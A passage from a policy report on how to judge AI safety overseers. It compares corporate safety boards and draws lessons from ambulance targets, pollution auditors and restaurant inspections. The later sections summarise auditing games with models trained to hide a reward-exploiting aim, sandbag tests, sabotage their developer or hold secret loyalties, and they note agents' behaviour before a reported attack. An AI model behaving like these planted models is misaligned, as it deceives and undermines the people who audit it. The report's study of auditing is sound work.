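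In September 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He wanted outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard would be more demanding than counting meetings or delays, but much of the committee's work is confidential.

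Directors can also learn about problems from employees, if they are willing to speak. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other internal bodies. They warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the way the company had handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. The researchers are one side in a dispute, and their letter does not show that anyone withheld a particular warning. But staff at Texas City left some incidents unreported because they feared the consequences, according to the 2005 business plan there.

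### Anthropic's trust and Meta's Oversight Board

Anthropic and Meta have also given outsiders a formal role, but neither arrangement resembles OpenAI's committee. Under Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as the company described it in 2023, trustees can elect some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They influence launches only through the directors they elect, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

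Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about posts on the company's platforms, including some posts made with AI. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy advice, and the board cannot stop Meta from releasing an AI model. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who then helped select the other members. A trust funded by Meta pays them, so the company cannot cut one member's pay over an unwelcome ruling, but it decides whether to put more money into the trust.

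The last two columns of the table are inferences from what each body does, because none of the three has published any measures that others use to judge its members.

| Body | Main power | Public record of its work | Likely reason for praise | Likely reason for blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Can halt a release or require safeguards | Two formal delays, disclosed in court | Launches without a scandal | A costly delay, or a disaster after approval |
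| Anthropic's trust | Elects directors | The directors it has chosen | Respected appointments | A public conflict with shareholders |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding rulings on single posts | Published rulings and advice, with Meta's responses | Many rulings, and advice that Meta adopts | Slow or unpopular rulings |

Meta's Oversight Board publishes the most about its work, which makes it the easiest to judge by how much it produces. Like internal auditors, its members could raise the share of their recommendations that Meta adopts by recommending only what the company is willing to do. Anthropic's trust produces little that outsiders can count, so they may judge it by the reputations of the directors it elects. A respected director may still know little about testing AI models, as BP's directors knew little about refineries.

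### The pull of the share price

Investors see the cost of a delayed launch immediately, but they cannot see a disaster the delay may have prevented. To protect safety decisions from investor pressure, OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making those decisions. The mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity.

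That rule is clear, but the people who apply it have several roles. In September 2026, Kolter was the only director Not For Private Gain could identify who served on the non-profit's board but not the company's. Two recently appointed directors also ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. The coalition considers these roles possible conflicts of interest but does not show that they influenced a decision.

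OpenAI's non-profit owns shares in the company worth close to $200 billion, which are meant to pay for its charitable work. If a delay lowered the share price by 2 percent, the non-profit would lose about $4 billion on paper. A director who cared only about charity could therefore have as strong a reason as an investor to protect the share price. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would make such losses visible every trading day.

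The committee's two formal delays are evidence that it does not simply follow the share price. It is hard to predict how a public listing would affect its decisions. A serious incident could reduce the company's value by far more than a month's delay would, so investors who took that risk seriously might want a stricter committee.

### Weak powers and bad figures

Better performance metrics cannot make up for a safety board's lack of authority, even if the board has excellent information. If Meta's Oversight Board received every test result for a new AI model and considered the model dangerous, it could publish its concerns, but Meta could still release the model, however outsiders judged the board's performance.

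BP's directors set the limits on the chief executive's authority and could have demanded separate figures for each refinery or questioned the budget cuts. More power would not have helped them much while they believed safety was improving. Mid Staffordshire's directors also ran their own organisation and could have acted on complaints and death rates. Their failure is harder to blame on missing information, because patients and staff were trying to inform them.

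OpenAI's committee has strong powers on paper, but the company has not publicly defined which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. If it had that authority but heard nothing about the agents' behaviour, the company's internal reporting needs fixing. If it heard about the behaviour in June but had no say over tests, it needs wider powers. If it knew, could have acted and chose to wait, the pressures on its members deserve attention, including any worry about delaying the next model.

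Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when it informed the committee and how the committee responded. It wants these details in the first annual public report the agreements require. A count of meetings or delays alone would not show which of these explanations is right.

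## Which metrics to avoid, and what to measure instead

Judging overseers without any metrics would also have drawbacks. British ambulance services improved a great deal under a target with consequences, even though some of them cheated. Researchers have tested ways to make cheating harder and to reward people for finding what others miss, most thoroughly with pollution auditors in India. In AI, several teams have measured how well auditors find planted flaws, but nobody seems to have tested what happens when an auditor's pay or standing depends on the result.

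### What England's ambulance targets achieved

All four UK countries adopted the target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening ambulance calls within eight minutes, but only England made it part of a public rating. From 2002, each English service received zero to three stars, and chief executives of services with zero stars risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, treated this difference as a natural experiment.

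In 2000–01, before the ratings, 3 of 32 English services met the target. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 did, and the worst service had improved from 42 percent to 68 percent. When the Welsh service missed the target, the government lowered it to 65 percent and then 60 percent, and the service missed those as well. Scotland stayed below 60 percent, and Northern Ireland reached 51 percent in 2005–06. Both had later deadlines, which may explain part of the gap. Lack of money does not explain the Welsh result, because Wales spent more per head than rural English services.

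Some of the English improvement was false, but the altered response times mentioned at the start of this report raised a service's performance by at most 6 percent, compared with an overall improvement of up to 20 percent. The effects of other problems are harder to measure. Each service decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share of calls classed that way varied fivefold between services. Staff alleged that some services moved ambulances from rural areas to towns, where they could reach more patients in time. The ratings did not cover how often crews reached less urgent patients within eight minutes, and that figure hardly improved.

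The government had said the ambulance response-time target could save up to 1,800 lives a year, but Bevan and Hamblin doubt that faster recorded times saved that many. They suggest also counting how many cardiac arrest patients regain a pulse. If response times improved but that number did not, someone should ask how the service achieved its times. They also argue that if nobody wants to game a measure, probably nobody takes it seriously, so its designers should plan for gaming from the start. This reasoning supports keeping some metrics for AI overseers and pairing each with a second measure that would expose manipulation, although ambulance crews do not oversee anyone and a response time is easier to measure than a hidden danger.

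### Six metrics to avoid as targets

Publishing a number can be enough to make it a target, as the SEC's case count suggested. Bevan and Hamblin describe a Wisconsin experiment in which hospitals whose safety rankings were public made greater efforts to improve than hospitals that received their results privately.

The metrics below are useful to track but risky to use as targets. The evidence in the table comes from earlier sections, except for the experiment on client-chosen auditors, which is described after the table.

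| Metric | Risks it hides | Evidence | Safer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts of inspections, cases or models tested | Those that take longest to examine | Strong for the SEC, which filed easier cases as its year ended; none for AI | Publish the hours spent on each kind of risk; weighting items by effort, as OSHA did, is only a partial remedy |
| On-time rate alone | Those that only slow or repeated tests reveal | Strong that FDA approvals moved with the deadline, moderate that safety suffered; in AI, only that small test budgets hide abilities | Report which checks the team dropped to finish on time |
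| Low incident numbers | Failures that cause no visible harm at first | Strong that hospitals that search harder find more; weak on whether a target makes staff search less; one training run in AI | Add the share of activity monitored and the share of planted faults caught |
| Client satisfaction | Faults that are embarrassing or costly to repair | Testimony about surveys; an experiment on auditors whom clients choose | Ask clients whether reports were clear, and ignore the answers when deciding pay or renewal |
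| Attack success rate | Harms that are slow to produce or outside the brief | Strong, and from AI, that the rate can mislead; moderate, from software bounties, that pay redirects effort | Compare versions of one model using the same attacks, number of tries and judge |
| Plan completion | Those that appear after the team has made its plan | Testimony only | Reserve hours for new risks, and let the board swap one audit for another |

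### Paying pollution auditors to be accurate

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures pollution on three visits and reports to the state's pollution control board. Until the experiment, every factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

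Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual arrangement. The others had a system with four new parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
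- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced back-checks of 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers also back-checked plants under the usual system, without warning their auditors. Those auditors had reported 7 percent of plants as above the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found 59 percent above it. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

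| Result near the end of the second year | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one, so hiring more honest firms does not fully explain the improvement.

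Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 percent. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been chance. The overall effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

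The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties and often remained above the limit even after the reduction. A regulator that counted only compliant readings would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

Because the plants received all the changes as a package, the experiment cannot establish how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because an auditor still gains from a reputation for leniency without random assignment, and a plant can secretly pay an assigned auditor for a good report if there are no back-checks. There is some separate evidence for accuracy pay, since the pollution that auditors reported fell throughout the first year and then jumped when accuracy pay began. But the researchers did not randomly assign accuracy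 pay, so another change between the two years could have caused the jump.

The pay formula averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the back-checks, so a reading that was too high for one pollutant could cancel out one that was too low for another. An AI version should penalise errors in both directions.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that leaves neither officials nor auditors any choice, according to J-PAL. The experiment is the best evidence for having someone other than the developer choose and pay an AI auditor. But Gujarat's regulator already had the power to close plants, and about a tenth of the plants in the study had lost their water or electricity at least once in the previous year. Honest reports may achieve less where nobody can act on them. Pollution is also a physical quantity, so a second person can measure it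 in the same way. A back-check of an AI audit can catch careless or invented results, but it will not find a danger that neither team tests for.

### Faults planted on purpose

A seeded test directly measures what an overseer misses. Someone plants a fault, the overseer searches without knowing what it is, and the manager compares the overseer's report with the planted fault. The AI version is an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another tries to find it.

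*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a game in which teams looked for a hidden flaw in a model. The model aimed to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and it had learned not to reveal this aim. Several teams found the flaw, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. An outside auditor without access to training data might fail for the same reason, however skilled its staff.

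A game should also include harmless models, or an auditor could score perfectly by flagging every model. Jordan and Joseph, in *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, describe a game with five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests while others were harmless decoys. In another game, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit methods. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and three successes out of three are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37 percent.

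Larger samples are difficult to get with human auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that they take a lot of time and cannot replay the same game once they know the answer. An automated auditor can start each investigation afresh. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used one on 56 models covering 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of investigations. The best additional tool, which generated many passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent.

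These rates are lenient in one way, because they don't penalize the auditor for nine wrong guesses. Developers would soon ignore a real team that sent them nine false alarms with every correct finding. But the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

### When auditors learn the planted kinds

If managers judge auditors by the planted faults they find, auditors have a reason to become good at finding planted faults, which may differ from real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditing success depended greatly on how they had planted the faulty behaviour. The best tool succeeded about 85 percent of the time on models trained on documents that described the behaviour, but its overall average implies only about 31 percent on models trained on example conversations. The same team could therefore look excellent or poor depending on which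 kind of model its manager used to test it. Real faults arise in ordinary training, so it's possible that neither figure applies to them.

How much a tool helps also depends on the kind of fault. With summaries of conversations from an automated testing tool called Petri, the auditor identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 with conversation alone. But it found a planted concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. A team could therefore raise its score by learning which faults its manager usually plants and choosing its tools to match.

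*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* nevertheless argues for judging auditing tools by how much they help on standard tests, because researchers otherwise struggle to tell whether they are making progress. The essay warns that methods could end up working only on planted flaws. It adds that leaks would ruin a test, because most of the work in an audit is thinking of the right hypothesis, and confirming it is fairly easy. One critic replied that chasing a score leads researchers away from the deeper explanations the field needs. The author answered that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove that an insight is real.

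As a partial remedy, the essay suggests auditing released models and using the problems people later discovered as the answer key. For example, an auditor could examine the sycophantic version of GPT-4o without being told what was wrong with it. The flaws in such models arose naturally, but the answer key includes only those that someone eventually noticed. An AI auditor may also have read about the case during training. Managers could make planted faults more useful by using each kind once and reporting results on new kinds separately.

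### Rewards for surprising errors

Planted faults cover only what the planter thought of. *Beat the Machine*, an older experiment by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, paid people to find errors that the owners of web-page filters did not expect. A filter's uncertainty about a page gives some warning that it may be wrong, but a confident mistake comes with no such warning and is very hard to find by sampling. The paper gives the example of a filter that is right 95 percent of the time when fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech. Reviewers would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the filter had passed, and about 1,000 of the pages they read would be harmless ones that it had wrongly flagged.

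The researchers asked online workers to submit pages that the filter would misclassify. At first, every error earned the same bonus, and workers submitted harmless pages that the filter had flagged, because those were easiest to find. Some workers submitted random pages and insisted that the filter was wrong. The researchers then set a separate task for each type of error, had trusted reviewers confirm the submissions, and paid more the more confident the filter had been, up to 50 cents for an error made with complete confidence.

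| Filter | Errors among pages chosen by sampling | Errors among pages workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the filter had classified a page as harmless with complete confidence, whereas ordinary sampling mostly found near misses. This compares a whole system with ordinary sampling, so it does not prove that the sliding bonus caused the improvement. The failure of the flat bonus is better evidence that the details of a bonus matter.

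A developer could adapt the idea by recording, before red-teaming begins, how confident its staff are that each kind of failure will not occur. Red-teamers would earn the most for failures that staff had confidently ruled out or had not listed. That would reward discoveries that the bonus schemes described earlier pay nothing for. A developer could save money by claiming to be unsure about everything, but it would then have to defend releasing a model it had so many doubts about. Someone would also have to judge severity separately, because an unexpected failure can be trivial.

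### Fresh inspectors

Overseers can also find more problems just because they are new to a place. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) analysed 426,831 restaurant inspections in Florida between 2004 and 2010. Inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported 9.4 violations on average, compared with 7.4 for those who had been there before. After adjusting for differences between inspectors and restaurants, Jin and Lee estimate that a new inspector reports 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector would have reported on a second visit.

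The study offers two explanations for why new inspectors report more violations than returning ones. The first is that restaurants learn what each inspector cares about most. A restaurant whose inspector cares about bathrooms may clean the bathrooms and neglect food temperatures until someone else arrives. The second is that inspectors seem to pay less attention when they return, which accounts for about half to two thirds of the original gap. Bribery is an unlikely cause, because only 1.6 percent of regular inspections led to fines and a separate office set the amount. Nobody rechecked the restaurants, so some of the extra violations may have been false alarms.

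In a simulation, assigning inspectors at random within each district raised the share of first visits from 27 percent to more than 80 percent, and inspectors found 11 to 18 percent more violations. If training could make every inspector as strict as the strictest one, the increase in violations found would have been at least 12 times as large. More rotation also increases travel, which reduces the number of inspections.

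AI developers may learn a tester's habits, as restaurants learn an inspector's. But evaluators need time to learn how a developer's systems work, and rotating a whole team would lose that knowledge. A smaller trial would keep the team, add one newcomer to each evaluation, and ask for that person's findings before the others share theirs.

### A scorecard for an evaluation team

The scorecard below combines several of these ideas for an imaginary evaluation team with 10,000 staff hours a year. All the figures are invented, and nobody seems to have tested such a scorecard.

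| Item | Result for the year | How the team could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults found, by severity | 9 of 10 minor, 4 of 6 serious, 1 of 4 severe; 2 false alarms on 10 sound models | Study old planted faults, or report every model as suspect | Plant new kinds each year, and count false alarms |
| Misses traced after release | Warned of 6 of the 10 serious failures that came to light within a year | Issue vague warnings about everything, or argue that a failure was not serious | Have outsiders do the tracing, and count only warnings specific enough to act on |
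| Hours on unlisted risks | 1,200 hours, or 12% | Relabel routine work | Have an outsider read a log of what the team tried, including null results |
| Back-check agreement | 53 of 60 results | Compare notes with the second team, or run mainly easy tests | Choose the sample at random after the team has filed its results, and hide them from the second team |

The team found 14 of the 20 planted faults, or 70 percent. If a minor fault counts as 1 point, a serious one as 3 and a severe one as 10, it earned 31 of 68 points, or 46 percent. The weighted figure is more useful because it reflects the team's weakness on severe faults, of which it found one out of four. But that result is consistent with a true detection rate for severe faults anywhere from about 1 percent to about 81 percent, so managers should combine several years of results before they reward or punish anyone.

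The team can learn most from the four traced misses by examining each one separately. Suppose it had never tested for one of the failures, had run too few trials to see two others, and had seen the fourth but dismissed it. Those findings would call for a broader search, a larger budget and a better way to handle disagreement, respectively. A miss rate of 40 percent would not show why the failures were missed or how to fix the process. The rate also arrives at least a year late. It depends on how closely other people watch released models, so the team must not be in charge of that monitoring.

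Hours spent searching for unlisted risks are a weak measure because a team can spend them badly. They are on the scorecard because these searches usually find nothing, so any measure based on findings would discourage searching. Counting hours also keeps a team from dropping the search to meet a deadline or stick to its plan.

Two teams can agree on most test results even when they find mostly different failures. Suppose the first team reported failures in 6 of 60 tests, the second reported failures in 9, and 4 of these were the same. The teams would agree on 53 of the 60 results, or 88 percent, but 49 of those would be tests in which neither team found anything. Of the 11 failures that at least one team found, both found only 4.

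The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. The second team found 4 of the first team's 6 failures, which suggests that it finds about two thirds of all failures. If its 9 failures are two thirds of the total, the total is about 13.5. The teams found 11 between them, so they both missed two or three. This calculation assumes that the teams search independently. If they use the same methods, they will tend to miss the same failures, and the true number will be higher.

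Managers should not add the four items into one score, because the team would then look for the easiest points, probably by recording more hours as work on unlisted risks. Keeping the weights secret might help, but only under the narrow conditions described earlier. Back-checks are the best candidate for influencing pay, because the Gujarat experiment tested them together with accuracy bonuses. However, an AI team should be paid for finding the same failures as a second team, not for agreeing that tests were clean. The other three items are better used to start an inquiry.

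The scorecard also takes time from testing. If the team spends 8,000 hours on tests, repeating 20 percent of them, as in Gujarat, could take another 1,600 hours. A small institute might start with 5 percent. Outside auditors could use the same items, although at the lower levels of assurance they would seldom have enough access to trace a miss to its cause. A developer with several evaluation teams could introduce the scorecard for a random half of them and compare which serious failures each half missed over the next two years. This would be the first direct measurement of how a metric changes what AI overseers find, though the result would be rough with so few teams.
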